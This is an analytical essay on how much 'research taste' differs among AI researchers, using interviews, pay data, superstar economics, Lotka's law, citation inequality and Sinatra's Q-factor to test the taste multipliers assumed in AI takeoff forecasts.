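Insiders disagree, which is another reason for caution. In March 2024, Forethought's five interviewees also estimated specific gains from replacing the staff with many fast copies. The copies would be only as able as the staff, so these estimates concern the effect of more thought rather than more talent. They are still relevant to taste, because much of taste consists of designing better experiments and setting better priorities.

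| Researcher | Gain from better-designed experiments | Gain from better use of staff and compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 20% |
| 2 | Less than from eliminating bugs (1.5x to 2x) | About the same as from eliminating bugs |
| 3 | 2x to 4x | 10x to 100x |
| 4 | 2x to 5x | "Doesn't matter very much" |
| 5 | 10% to 15% | 5% |

The answers for experiment design range from 10% to 5x, and those for resources from 5% to 100x. One researcher argued that selecting experiments is a crucial skill but that many people are already good at it, and that noise in the results limits how good anyone can get. This would mean that the best researchers can't be far ahead of competent ones. Another thought that the value of experiments probably follows a power law, so better selection would find more of the rare, very valuable ones. That would allow a large gap between the best researchers and competent ones,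 but it wouldn't show that such a gap exists among humans.

There is more agreement that taste is a separate skill. Of the 25 researchers that Field and colleagues interviewed, 15 distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two said the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad. A PhD student pointed out that even experts with decades of experience struggle with this. None of this measures how much researchers differ, and the student's remark could even suggest that the best researchers are not very far ahead of the others.

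### "10x" and "10,000x" researchers

According to an old saying in software, the best engineers are ten times as good as the average. In late 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter, "sure 10x engineers are cool but damn those 10,000x engineer/researchers". Reuters took Altman to mean that the best AI researchers are 10,000 times as effective as the average.

The tweet makes more sense as a remark about economic value, since one good idea can improve a product that a billion people use. It can't be right as a statement about taste. If the best of 1,000 researchers had 10,000 times the median researcher's taste and taste were lognormal, σ would be almost 3, compared with 0.42 in the December model. A researcher at the 90th percentile would then have 46 times the median researcher's taste, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland's respondents put even the very best at only about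 six times.

Altman also had reasons to talk up star researchers. OpenAI was competing to recruit them, and investors put money into companies that have them. Murati's startup, for example, had no product when it was about to close a record first round of funding because of its team.

In the summer of 2025, after Meta had hired several OpenAI researchers, Sam Altman told OpenAI staff that Meta had missed its top choices and gone "quite far down their list" (Fortune, 2025). In August, he told CNBC that companies were betting on a "medium-sized handful of people" to find the remaining ideas needed for superintelligence. But he thought many more people could do such work: many thousands whom OpenAI could find, and probably tens or hundreds of thousands worldwide. *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet* (Ma, 2025) reported both remarks. People involved in recruiting had told Reuters that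 the elite group numbered from a few dozen to about a thousand.

Altman sees more of OpenAI's research than almost anyone, but he doesn't compare what different researchers achieve with the same resources in any of these statements. The statements also suited OpenAI's needs at the time. He said the best researchers were worth thousands of others while OpenAI was hiring, but when it was losing people, he said there were thousands more to be found.

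Researchers tell more specific stories about "yolo runs" ("you only live once"). Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) describes these as training runs in which a researcher makes many ambitious changes at once, relying on intuition that they will work together. Most people would have to test the changes one by one. Jason Wei, an AI researcher who has worked at Google and OpenAI, writes in *Life lessons from reinforcement learning* about a researcher who was more successful at yolo runs, as an example of someone with strengths that Wei lacked and could not copy. Wei had little to gain from admitting this. The term also appears in the title of a July 2024 podcast episode, Latent Space's *The 10,000x Yolo Researcher Metagame*, with Yi Tay, who had co-led the PaLM 2 language model at Google and then trained large models from scratch at Reka, a startup. Tay has done such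 runs himself, but a small company competing with Google also benefits if people believe that intuition can make up for a smaller budget.

A successful yolo run can save a lot of compute. Suppose a team has ten changes to test. Testing each separately and then all of them together takes 11 runs. A researcher whose intuition is always right needs only one run, a taste multiplier of 11. If only one yolo run in four succeeds, the researcher needs four runs on average and the multiplier falls to 2.75. If only one in 11 succeeds, yolo runs save nothing. The real multiplier is probably lower than these figures, because a failed yolo run gives little indication of which change caused the failure.

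Estimating the multiplier requires data on failures as well as successes, but people tend to tell stories only about the successes. If 100 researchers with identical judgement each try two yolo runs with a one in ten chance of success, on average one of them will succeed both times. Colleagues would probably remember that person as having remarkable intuition.

### What the best researchers earn

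Employers' pay offers have one advantage over opinions, which is that a company loses money if it is wrong. The differences are large:

| Group | Approximate yearly pay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Postdoctoral researcher | $50,000 | Epoch AI |
| Top engineer at a big technology company | $542,000 | Reuters |
| Typical researcher at a frontier AI company | $1 million | Epoch AI |
| Top researcher at OpenAI | Over $10 million | Reuters |
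| Top researcher at Google DeepMind | $20 million | Reuters |
| "Superstar" AI researcher | Over $30 million | Epoch AI |

The lower pay figures come from surveys and pay databases, while those for top researchers come from news reports and anonymous sources, and the highest are the least certain. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million, and more than that in yearly pay. Reuters treated this as an allegation. Altman made it on his brother's podcast and had an interest in making a rival look desperate. According to Ma, one offer reportedly exceeded $1 billion.

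A superstar thus earns about 30 times as much as a typical researcher at the same kind of company. If taste differed that much, that alone would be enough to give the December model an acceleration as strong as April's. Kokotajlo and Lifland don't claim a difference this large, but they cite pay as evidence that researchers differ substantially.

### How small differences in ability produce large differences in pay

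The economist Sherwin Rosen explained in 1981 why some people earn vastly more than others who are almost as good. This superstar effect requires that one person's work can reach a large market, and that a larger number of less able people are a poor substitute for a better one, as two slower sprinters are for a faster one. Epoch AI gives the example of Usain Bolt, who won the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds, a margin of about 1%, and received far more than 1% more attention and reward than the runner-up.

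Pay differs more within occupations where one person's work can reach more people. In American data that Epoch AI collected, actors at the 90th percentile earn 4.2 times as much as the median actor. For truck drivers, who can each drive only one truck at a time, the ratio is 1.4.

AI research meets both conditions. According to Epoch AI, almost a billion people use ChatGPT, and a handful of models serve them all, so one researcher's improvement reaches everyone. And because compute limits the number of experiments, a company can't make up for poorly chosen ones by hiring more researchers. Epoch AI imagines a company that can run ten large experiments at a time. A very good researcher gets useful insights from two of the ten, and a superstar gets them from three. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, since they mostly arrive at the same two insights.

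The superstar's taste multiplier in this example is only 1.5. But if each insight is worth $50 million to the company and a very good researcher earns $1 million, the company could pay the superstar up to $51 million, or 51 times as much, before it would do better to hire the other researcher.

In a 2008 model of chief executives, Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier worked out how competition between employers sets such pay. In the model, talent multiplies the value of whatever a person manages, so the largest company gains most from the most talented executive and outbids the others. It only has to offer slightly more than the next largest company would, so each person's pay exceeds that of the next most talented by the difference in talent times the value of the next largest company.

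The same reasoning applies to three AI projects that each need a lead researcher. In this invented example, Dev is the least talented, Eve is 5% better than Dev, and Fay is 10% better than Dev:

| Researcher | Talent | Value of project if Dev led it | Pay | Pay if every project were worth a tenth as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | 1.00 | $0.5 billion | $1 million | $1 million |
| Eve | 1.05 | $2 billion | $26 million | $3.5 million |
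| Fay | 1.10 | $10 billion | $126 million | $13.5 million |

The company with the smallest project would gain $25 million (5% of $0.5 billion) by hiring Eve instead of Dev, so Eve's employer must pay Eve at least that much more than Dev earns. Eve's employer would gain $100 million (5% of $2 billion) by hiring Fay instead, so Fay's employer must pay Fay at least that much more than Eve earns. Fay therefore earns 126 times as much as Dev for being 10% better. In the last column, their talent is unchanged, but Fay earns only 13.5 times as much as Dev because less money is at stake.

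Gabaix and Landier found an even more extreme pattern when they fitted their model to large American companies. Replacing the 250th most talented chief executive with the most talented would have raised the company's value by only 0.016%, although the top executive earned more than five times as much. This estimate depends on the model being right, but it shows that inferring ability from pay requires knowing how much money depends on the person's work.

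Researchers' pay also covers things other than taste. Epoch AI notes that top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run, and that many of them manage teams. A company may also pay to keep someone away from a rival. Two sources told Reuters that OpenAI had offered a few researchers $2 million bonuses and at least $20 million in extra equity when they showed interest in joining Safe Superintelligence, the startup of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. An equally good colleague who showed no interest in leaving might have received neither.

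Pay can also understate differences in taste. Brown said that OpenAI's offer was not the best financially, so some top researchers evidently accept less money for more compute. If an employer already has several excellent researchers, another may add little and earn little extra, however far above the median that person is.

### What pay can still show

Pay shows that companies believe some researchers are worth far more than others, and that larger numbers of ordinary researchers can't replace them. Their pay can also give a rough idea of how much better these researchers would have to be to justify it, given how much of the company's research they influence.

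Suppose a company with OpenAI's 2024 research compute budget of about $5 billion values a gain in research at the cost of the compute it would otherwise need. A researcher who got 2% more out of the whole budget would then be worth an extra $100 million a year. The table shows how much better than the next available candidate a researcher would have to be at using compute to justify two amounts of extra pay:

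| Share of the compute the researcher influences | Taste needed for an extra $20 million | Taste needed for an extra $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1.004x | 1.02x |
| A tenth | 1.04x | 1.2x |
| A hundredth | 1.4x | 3x |
| A thousandth | 5x | 21x |

Companies pay these sums to people they expect to shape whole models, and for such people an advantage of a few per cent in taste can be enough to justify the pay. The required advantage is smaller still if being first with a better model is worth more to the company than the compute saved. The reported pay would imply very large differences in taste if companies instead divided their compute equally among 1,000 researchers, as in the last row.

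Oliver Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, has used a similar argument against large taste multipliers. Sourbut thinks that taste varies fairly smoothly and that competition magnifies its value. In Sourbut's view, this explains high pay at companies with fairly small workforces better than a steep power law in research talent does, though Sourbut accepts that such pay seems at first to favour the power law. A company that releases a better model slightly earlier can charge high prices until others catch up, and it wins customers who may stay. It can earn twice as much as its rivals without being twice as good. A small difference in taste is then worth a lot of money, so the few people with a recognised record of good taste can command very high pay.

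This would also explain why companies spend heavily on compute instead of hiring many more researchers. Sourbut thinks that additional researchers working in parallel add little, and that those with poor taste can even slow progress. New companies with enough capital have also caught up with established ones every year, which would be harder if progress depended mostly on a few irreplaceable people.

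The rapid rise in pay supports Sourbut. In the first half of 2025, sources described packages of $10 million to $20 million a year for top researchers, and by June Altman alleged offers of $100 million. Companies had become willing to risk more money on researchers, who cannot have become five or ten times better within a few months.

But competition magnifies large differences as well as small ones, so high pay fits Sourbut's view without proving it. Epoch AI concludes only that a hundredfold gap in pay could come from a much smaller gap in quality, and that copying a top researcher might therefore speed up AI research less than the pay gap suggests. It adds that people who expect an intelligence explosion probably don't rely much on pay as evidence.

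Pay is some evidence against assuming both that the best researchers have much better taste and that they influence a large share of compute. If a researcher had 3.7 times the median's taste and influenced a tenth of a $5 billion compute budget, replacing them with a median researcher would cost the company the equivalent of $1.35 billion of compute a year. But the usual pay gap between top and typical researchers is $10 million to $30 million. Either the best researchers influence much less than a tenth of the compute, or their advantage is smaller than 3.7x, or companies keep nearly all of the value these researchers create. Companies could keep that value if rivals can't tell who has good taste, and Sourbut thinks good taste is hard to identify in advance.

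## How unequal papers and citations are

Papers and citations, which people have counted for a century, are closer to a record of what researchers have done than pay is, since pay reflects what employers expect from them. Both papers and citations are far more unequal than taste is in the AI Futures Model, where the best of 1,000 researchers has 3.7 times as much taste as the median researcher. How much more unequal they are depends on which researchers a study includes and how it divides credit among them.

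### Lotka's chemists and physicists

In *The frequency distribution of scientific productivity* (1926), the American statistician Alfred Lotka asked how much people of different ability contribute to scientific progress. He first measured volume by counting the entries for each of the 6,891 personal names beginning with A or B in the 1907–1916 index of *Chemical Abstracts*, which covered practically all current work in chemistry. To take some account of quality, he also counted the entries for 1,325 physicists in a short book of historical tables by Felix Auerbach, which listed only outstanding contributions up to 1900. When a work had several authors, Lotka credited only the senior one.

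About 58% of the chemists had a single entry, 15% had two and 7% had three. When Lotka plotted the number of people against the number of entries, with both axes logarithmic, the points lay close to a straight line with a slope of about −2. This is his inverse-square law: the number of people with n papers is 1/n² of the number with one. The shares must add up to 1, and the series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... adds up to π²/6, so the share with one paper is 6/π², or about 61%:

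share of authors with exactly n papers = 0.61 / n²

Under Lotka's law, the share of authors with n or more papers is approximately 0.61/n, which falls to one in 1,000 when n is about 600. The median author has one paper, so the top-to-median ratio at the 99.9th percentile is also about 600.

Lotka's own chemists came nowhere near this. The seventh most prolific, at about the 99.9th percentile, had 80 entries. Lotka fitted his line only to people with up to 30 entries, because too few people had more than that to show a steady pattern. This excluded 71 chemists, almost exactly the top 1%, so the ratio of 600 extrapolates the law to people Lotka did not use to derive it. Bensman and Smolinsky (2016), in *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity*, object that he cut off 91% of the range of entry counts, and that a straight line on logarithmic axes is unreliable evidence for a power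 law.

The inverse-square law predicts more very productive chemists than Lotka found. It predicts 137 with more than 30 entries and 42 with more than 100, whereas his table has 71 and 4. Lotka thought that the law, if anything, predicted slightly too few very productive people, but the person he singled out, the Swiss biochemist Emil Abderhalden, was an exception. Abderhalden had 346 entries in ten years, and Lotka noted that he had help.

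Smolinsky (2015), in *Discrete power law with exponential cutoff and Lotka's Law*, fitted the complete data with a power law in which each additional paper also reduces the number of authors by a further 1.7%. This extra reduction has little effect at five papers, but it makes authors with 300 papers almost 200 times rarer than they would be without it. The curve fits much better than a pure power law, and is close to the actual number of chemists even at the highest paper counts. The last two columns below are new calculations from the two formulas.

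| Rank among chemists | Entries in Lotka's table | Inverse-square law | Smolinsky's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 31 | 61 | 34 |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 80 | 608 | 92 |

Auerbach's physicists were somewhat less unequal than the chemists. The top 1% of physicists had 11% of the outstanding contributions, while the top 1% of chemists had 16% of all entries. However, Auerbach's book included only physicists with at least one outstanding contribution, so its median physicist, who had one, was already far above the median physicist in the world.

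### Price's law and later tests

In 1963, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed that the number of people who write half of a field's papers is the square root of its total number of authors. Ten people would write half the papers in a field of 100, and 100 people would write half in a field of 10,000. Output would therefore be more concentrated in larger fields, with half the papers coming from the top 10% of authors in the smaller field and the top 1% in the larger one.

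Lotka's chemists don't fit Price's law, which predicts that the 83 most prolific (the square root of 6,891) would have half the entries. They had only 18%, and it took about 600 chemists, or 9%, to reach half. In *Price distribution*, Glänzel and Schubert (1985) derived a probability distribution that satisfies Price's law exactly, and found no empirical support for it as a model of how much scientists publish.

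Lotka's law has a better reputation, partly because some of its tests were lenient. Coile (1978), in *Lotka's Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity*, rechecked two reports that the law also held outside the natural sciences. One, on the first decade of the history journal *Technology and Culture*, took the number of people with one article as given and predicted only the rest, so it didn't test the law on the largest group. Coile removed the co-authors, as Lotka had done, and started from the total number of authors instead. The law then predicted that 61% of them would have one article, but 76% did. The other report, on writers about map libraries, failed in the same way.

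*Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity in the Scholarly Publications* (2021) concludes that 23,460 authors in AI follow Lotka's inverse-square law, but its own numbers contradict this. It reports a gap of up to 20 percentage points between the cumulative shares of authors that the law predicts and the real ones. If the law held, chance would produce a gap of more than about one point in only 1 in 100 samples of this size. The study therefore can't supply a productivity ratio for AI researchers.

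The broader finding that a few people write a large share of the papers is much better supported than either formula. Ruiz-Castillo and Costas (2014), in *The Skewness of Scientific Productivity*, studied 9.6 million researchers who published in academic journals between 2003 and 2011. They divided science into 30 fields, which differ greatly in how many papers people write and how often they cite one another. After they adjusted for these differences in scale, the distribution of output was skewed in a very similar way in every field.

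### One-time authors, careers and teams

The median in these studies is often someone who hardly does research. Most of Lotka's chemists appeared once in ten years, and many of them were presumably students, teachers or industrial chemists. Leaving out the least productive shrinks the ratio quickly, as this new calculation from Lotka's table shows:

| Chemists included | Number | Median entries | Entries of the top 1 in 100 | Ratio |
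|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6,891 | 1 | 31 | 31 |
| At least 2 entries | 2,900 | 3 | 49 | 16 |
| At least 5 entries | 1,061 | 9 | 68 | 7.6 |
| At least 10 entries | 484 | 16 | 95 | 5.9 |

If the inverse-square law were exact, the ratio would be about 50 or more in every row. No row is an ideal comparison for an AI company. The ratio in the first row is surely too high because it includes people who did almost no research, and the last row leaves out people who worked full time but had little success.

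Modern databases have the same problem on a larger scale. Kwiek and Szymula (2023), in *Young Male and Female Scientists*, describe a study by John Ioannidis and colleagues of 15.2 million scientists who published between 1996 and 2011. Only about 1% of them published continuously throughout that period. Ruiz-Castillo and Costas's method also creates some one-time authors, because it counts a person who publishes in several fields as a separate author in each. A physicist with 40 papers in physics and one in biology is also counted as a biologist with one paper. This turns their 9.6 million researchers into 17.2 million authors.

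Surveys of working scientists avoid most of this and show less inequality. *Top Research Performance Over Three Decades* (Kwiek and Roszka, 2024) reports that Svein Kyvik found in 1989 that the most productive 20% of Norwegian scientists wrote about half of the country's research output by every measure he used. In comparison, the top 20% of Lotka's chemists had two-thirds of the entries.

The top performers in such surveys are also much less exceptional than the researchers in the takeoff models. Kwiek and Roszka list studies that define them as the top 20% of scientists in Norway, the top 12% in Italy or the top 10% in Poland. On a bell curve, somebody at the 90th percentile is 1.3 standard deviations above the median, while the best of 1,000 is 3.1 above it. The surveys therefore provide a good deal of evidence about researchers at the 90th percentile but very little about the best of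 1,000.

Top performers also don't always stay at the top. In *Once Highly Productive, Forever Highly Productive?*, Kwiek and Roszka (2022) compared scientists' productivity as associate professors and after promotion to full professor. Just over half of those in the highest class stayed there, which they read as strong persistence, and few people rose from the bottom class to the top. But almost half of the highest class dropped out of it, so a ratio from a single period exaggerates the lasting differences between people.

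Career length matters even more for citations than for papers. Suppose two scientists each publish two papers a year, and every paper collects citations at the same steady rate. If one has worked for five years and the other for 30, the older scientist has six times as many papers but 36 times as many citations, because the early papers have had longer to collect them. Comparing people of the same age would remove this difference, but most large studies mix ages.

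Coauthorship makes individual productivity harder to measure. The average article had between 1.7 and 5.3 authors in the fields that Ruiz-Castillo and Costas studied, and some physics articles had more than 3,000. Giving every author full credit inflates the counts in large collaborations. Ruiz-Castillo and Costas found essentially the same pattern when they divided each article among its authors, but this doesn't show that the remaining differences are between individuals. If a laboratory head has nine students, and each writes one paper a year with the head as the only coauthor, the head gets nine times as much credit as each student under either method, with nine papers to one under full credit and 4.5 to 0.5 under divided credit.

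Some of that ninefold lead could come from taste. If the head chose all nine problems well, the head's judgement improved nine projects, much as a senior researcher at an AI company can steer many colleagues' experiments. But the lead isn't evidence of taste if the head mainly raised the money, and the list of authors doesn't show which of these happened.

### Papers differ more than authors' output suggests

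Counting papers gives a breakthrough the same weight as a minor result. Citations correct for this to some extent, since they show how much other scientists used the work, or at least mentioned it. Citations are very unequally distributed, even among papers in the same journal. Per Seglen pointed out in the 1990s that a journal's average number of citations reveals little about any one article. In three biomedical journals, the less-cited half of the articles received roughly 20% of the citations, according to *Science deserves to be judged by its contents, not by its wrapping* (2017). Chatterjee, Ghosh and Chakrabarti (2016), in *Universality of Citation Distributions for Academic Institutions and Journals*, found that the most-cited 29% of a journal's papers typically get about 71% of its citations.

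Citation distributions have a similar shape across much of science. Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008), in *Universality of citation distributions*, divided each article's citations by the average for its discipline, so that an article with 30 citations where the average is 10 counts the same as one with six where the average is two. The distributions for the different disciplines then fell on a single curve. Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011), in *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, repeated the test on a large scale and found that many fields had similar distributions, but there were too many exceptions to call the curve universal.

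Differences between fields don't explain most of the inequality in citations. Crespo, Li and Ruiz–Castillo (2013), in *The Measurement of the Effect on Citation Inequality*, attribute only 14% of it to differences in citation habits between fields. They studied 4.4 million articles in 22 fields. Most of the spread would probably remain in a comparison within one field, such as machine learning.

Citations also vary widely among one person's papers. *Does Excellence Correspond to Universal Inequality Level?* (2025) examines 126,067 scientists with more than 100 papers each and finds that the most successful, including 80 Nobel laureates, tend to have citations spread especially unequally across their papers. They owe their reputations to a few papers that were cited far more than the rest of their work.

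This makes individual citation totals unstable. *Universality of Performance Indicators based on Citation and Reference Counts* (2011) gives 1.3 as a typical variance for the logarithm of an article's citations within a field (σ = 1.14). Suppose 1,000 identical scientists each wrote ten papers, with citations drawn at random from that distribution. The most cited scientist would have roughly five times the median total, more than the 3.7x that the AI Futures Model assumes for taste. With 100 papers each, the ratio would fall below 2.

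### The share of the top 1%

Nielsen and Andersen's *Global citation inequality is on the rise* (2021) measures how citations are divided among authors. It covers 4,042,612 authors and 25,986,133 articles from 118 disciplines in the natural and medical sciences, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Research literature increasingly dominated by a few 'elite researchers'*. The most cited 1% of authors received 14% of all citations in 2000 and 21% in 2015, according to Times Higher Education's *Elite scientists increase stranglehold on academic publishing* (2021).

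A share can be turned into a top-to-median ratio if output is lognormal. The top 1% starts 2.33 standard deviations above the median researcher. But if each researcher counts in proportion to output, the centre of the bell curve moves up by σ standard deviations, because productive people now count for more. The top 1% then starts only 2.33 − σ above the centre, and its share of the total is:

share of the top 1% = Φ(σ − 2.33)

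Φ(x) is the fraction of a bell curve that lies below x. For the top 20%, the formula uses 0.84 instead of 2.33. With the AI Futures Model's σ of 0.42, the formula implies that the best 1% of researchers have just under 3% of all the taste in the company. The other rows of the table use the formula in reverse to find the σ and the ratio that each published share or count implies. All the ratios are new calculations except 3.7, which comes from a source.

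| Quantity | Concentration | σ | Ratio at the 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste in the AI Futures Model | Top 1% have 3% | 0.42 | 3.7 |
| Papers by Norwegian scientists | Top 20% have 50% | 0.84 | 13 |
| Auerbach's physicists | Top 1% have 11% | 1.13 | 32 |
| Citations in 2000 | Top 1% have 14% | 1.25 | 47 |
| Lotka's chemists | Top 1% have 16% | 1.35 | 64 |
| Citations in 2015 | Top 1% have 21% | 1.52 | 110 |

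The lognormal is only an approximation here. It gives 64 for the chemists, while Lotka's table has 80. It also can't describe a population in which more than half of people have exactly one paper. But such errors are small compared with the gap between 3.7 and 110.

If these ratios measured taste, they would settle the dispute over a taste-only singularity in favour of a fast one. In the December model, progress from better taste alone accelerates when the ratio exceeds 5.3. A ratio of 13 would give a b of 0.78, meaning that each doubling of research speed takes 78% as long as the one before, and a ratio of 110 would give 0.64. Those happen to be the ends of the range in the April forecast. A superintelligent AI researcher is three times as far above the median as the best human. With a ratio of 110, it would have 110³, or 1.3 million, times the median researcher's taste before the model's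 cap applied, compared with 51 times under the model's own ratio.

Citations seem to measure something other than scientists' judgement. The implied ratio more than doubled between 2000 and 2015, from 47 to 110, and judgement can hardly have become twice as unequal in 15 years. Times Higher Education noted that the rise coincided with more collaboration and more authors per paper. Aarhus University's *21 per cent of all citations go to the elite* also mentions the merging of research fields, big data and better measurement as possible causes, though further research would have to establish the link. According to Nielsen and Andersen, cited by Kwiek and Szymula, membership of the citation elite is also strongly correlated with age.

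The choice of baseline can also change the result. *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities* (2026), which compares inequality at eight universities, leaves out scientists with fewer than 500 citations and subtracts 500 from everyone else's total. Two scientists with 600 and 1,100 citations differ by a factor of 1.8 before the subtraction and 6 after it. This is a legitimate way to compare universities, but the resulting shares would be useless for estimating a taste multiplier.

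### Separating volume from quality

A scientist's citation total is their number of papers multiplied by their average citations per paper. The average is a closer measure of taste, since a scientist can write more papers just by running more experiments.

Ruiz-Castillo and Costas measured both factors and found them uncorrelated. That rules out using the number of papers as a stand-in for their quality. It also allows a rough subtraction, since the variances of independent factors add up on a logarithmic scale:

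σ² of total citations = σ² of papers + σ² of citations per paper

Given a σ of 1.52 for total citations, the spread in citations per paper depends on how unequal the number of papers is. If the number of papers varies as much as among Lotka's chemists, citations per paper have a σ of 0.70 and a ratio of 9 at the 99.9th percentile. If it varies only as much as in Norway, σ is 1.27 and the ratio is 50. These estimates combine data on chemists from before 1917 with data on scientists from 2015, so they mainly show how wide the uncertainty is. A proper estimate would need the number of papers and the citations per paper for the same people, all of the same age and in the same field.

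Even citations per paper measure taste only roughly. A paper can report one cheap experiment or a thousand expensive ones, and a scientist with a large budget can answer questions that others can't afford to study. Luck also varies from paper to paper, so the averages of people with only a few papers can look very different from one another. These problems tend to make the ratio too high.

In other ways, papers and citations understate differences in research taste. Co-authors with ordinary taste share the credit for an excellent colleague's ideas, which brings their average citation counts closer together. A scientist who recognises early that a line of research is hopeless saves months of work and computing time, but gets no paper or citations for it. For an AI company that can run only a limited number of experiments, avoiding such work may be one of the greatest benefits of good taste.

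## How much of the inequality is ability, luck or circumstance

In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957), William Shockley tried to explain why some scientists publish so much more than others. He counted the papers of staff at American laboratories, including Los Alamos and Brookhaven. Everyone on his lists had a research job, unlike many of Lotka's chemists, yet the fastest still published at least 50 times as fast as the slowest. Shockley found that publication rates fit a lognormal distribution, which is symmetrical around the median on a logarithmic scale, so the fastest would publish only about 7 times (the square root of 50) as fast as the median.

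### Eight skills that multiply

Shockley's explanation was that a paper needs many things to go right. He listed eight: thinking of a good problem, working on it, recognising a worthwhile result, deciding when to stop and write up, writing well, learning from criticism, submitting the paper, and persisting with the changes a journal asks for. If output is proportional to the eight multiplied together, someone who is 50% better than a colleague at each will produce about 25 times as much (1.5^8 = 25.6).

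Only some of the eight skills are research taste. Choosing the problem and recognising the result clearly are, and deciding when to stop might be. If a scientist is 50% better at all eight, the advantages multiply to about 25-fold overall, but to only 2.25-fold across the two skills that are clearly taste, or 3.4-fold if deciding when to stop is included. A 25-fold difference in papers therefore requires only a two- or threefold difference in taste.

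That figure describes the taste of the most productive scientist, who may not have the best taste. If the eight skills always go together, one person leads in all of them. If they are unrelated, almost nobody is far ahead in all eight, so each skill has to vary more between people to produce the same spread in output. In that case, if taste consists of k of the eight skills, it accounts for k/8 of the variance in the logarithm of output, and the ratio for taste is the output ratio raised to the power √(k/8). The table assumes that all eight skills vary equally and that the best of 1,000 researchers has 25.6 times the median output.

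| Skills that count as taste | Best-to-median ratio in taste if skills always go together | The same ratio if skills are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 7.3 |

Real skills presumably fall between these extremes. The range includes 5.3, the ratio above which better taste alone makes progress accelerate in the December model. If the output ratio is 13, as the figures for Norwegian scientists imply, three skills give a ratio of 2.6 to 4.8, which is below 5.3.

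Shockley never measured the eight skills separately, so the number eight and the equal weights are guesses. But whatever the true number and weights, taste varies less than output does, unless people with good taste tend to be worse at everything else.

Shockley also thought the lognormal shape pointed to some fundamental mental attribute, but luck that compounds can produce the same shape. If 1,000 scientists had identical ability, and each year luck either multiplied or divided each scientist's output by 1.2, their output would be roughly lognormal after 20 years. The luckiest would produce about 12 times as much as the median.

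In *Bibliometric indicators* (2017), Ruocco and colleagues model scholars as equally intelligent, but success makes further success more likely and reputation brings recognition. The model produces a distribution close to lognormal and fits real counts of papers and citations well. They concluded that a scholar's place in the distribution may have very little to do with merit. Because a model with no differences in intelligence fits the data, we can't infer how much ability matters from the shape of the distribution alone, though the fit doesn't show that scholars really are equal. Following the same people through many papers is more informative, since luck in individual papers should average out and a difference in ability should persist.

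### Luck multiplied by a personal factor

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed an equal-odds rule, which says that people's successes are roughly proportional to their attempts. If every scientist's papers had the same chance of success, the leading scientists would owe their position entirely to publishing more papers, and nobody would have a taste multiplier above 1. But the rule could also hold only within each career, with some scientists having better odds than others throughout.

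The evidence favours the second version. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, studied 2,887 physicists who had published in the *Physical Review* journals over at least 20 years. The paper that gained the most citations in its first ten years was equally likely to be a physicist's first, last or any in between. Most physicists published their top paper in the first 20 years of their careers, but only because they published most of their work then. The pattern also held in six other disciplines. Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2019), in *Success and luck in creative careers*, found it again among 1.2 million scientists in 14 fields, and among film-makers, musicians and authors.

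Sinatra and colleagues first tried a model in which papers by all scientists have the same odds and only the number of papers differs. It could not reproduce how the citations of a scientist's best paper rise with the number of papers or with the success of the scientist's other work. They then gave every scientist a personal factor, Q:

citations of a paper = Q × p

Here p is luck, which the model draws for each paper from the same distribution for everyone. Q stays constant through a career. Three of the physicists, who had each written about 100 papers, had Qs of 1.49, 3.31 and 9.99, so a typical paper by the third collected almost seven times as many citations as one by the first.

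Writing more papers does little to make up for a low Q. A physicist with a Q of 1.2 has to write about 100 papers to expect 30 citations for the most-cited one, while a physicist with a Q of 10 who writes the same number can expect 250. Doubling the number of papers would add 7 citations to the first physicist's expected maximum and more than 50 to the second's.

Q is lognormal, and the variance of its natural logarithm is 0.21. This gives a σ of 0.46 and the following ratio between the best of 1,000 physicists and the median:

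R = exp(3.09 × 0.46) ≈ 4.1

One caption in the paper labels 0.46 as the variance, which would give a ratio of 8, but 0.46 matches the standard deviation in the main text. The AI Futures Model's ratio for taste is 3.7, surprisingly close to the paper's 4.1. Putting 4.1 into the December model lowers b from 1.2 to 1.1, so progress from taste alone would still slow down.

The same physicists also allow a comparison that separate studies of papers and citations could not provide, because Sinatra and colleagues fitted the number of papers and Q together. These ratios are new calculations from their variances:

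| Quantity | Variance of the logarithm | Ratio at the 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Q (citations per paper, without luck) | 0.21 | 4.1 |
| Number of papers | 0.33 | 5.9 |
| The two multiplied | 0.72 | 14 |

The last variance is larger than the sum of the other two because physicists with a high Q also tend to write somewhat more papers. A ratio of only 4 in impact per paper is therefore compatible with a ratio of 14 in total impact, which is close to the ratio of 13 for papers in Norway.

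### How much luck hides

The variance of p is 0.93, more than four times that of Q, so luck accounts for about 82% of the differences between single papers. If the best of 1,000 physicists and a median one each publish a paper, the median physicist's will have more citations about 15% of the time. A physicist's average reflects Q as much as luck only after four or five papers. If research at AI companies is as noisy as physics, people there who judge colleagues by one or two famous results are probably judging mostly luck.

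Counting only big successes makes differences in Q look much larger. Just 5% of the physicists ever had a paper with 200 citations within ten years. Under the fitted distributions, a paper by the median physicist has about a 1 in 6,000 chance of reaching that level, compared with about 1 in 60 for a paper by the best of 1,000 physicists. A fourfold difference in typical impact therefore becomes a hundredfold difference in the rate of very big successes. For AI, the multiplier is about 4 if progress is the sum of many improvements, large and small, but it could be far higher for the same Q if a handful of breakthroughs provide nearly all of the progress.

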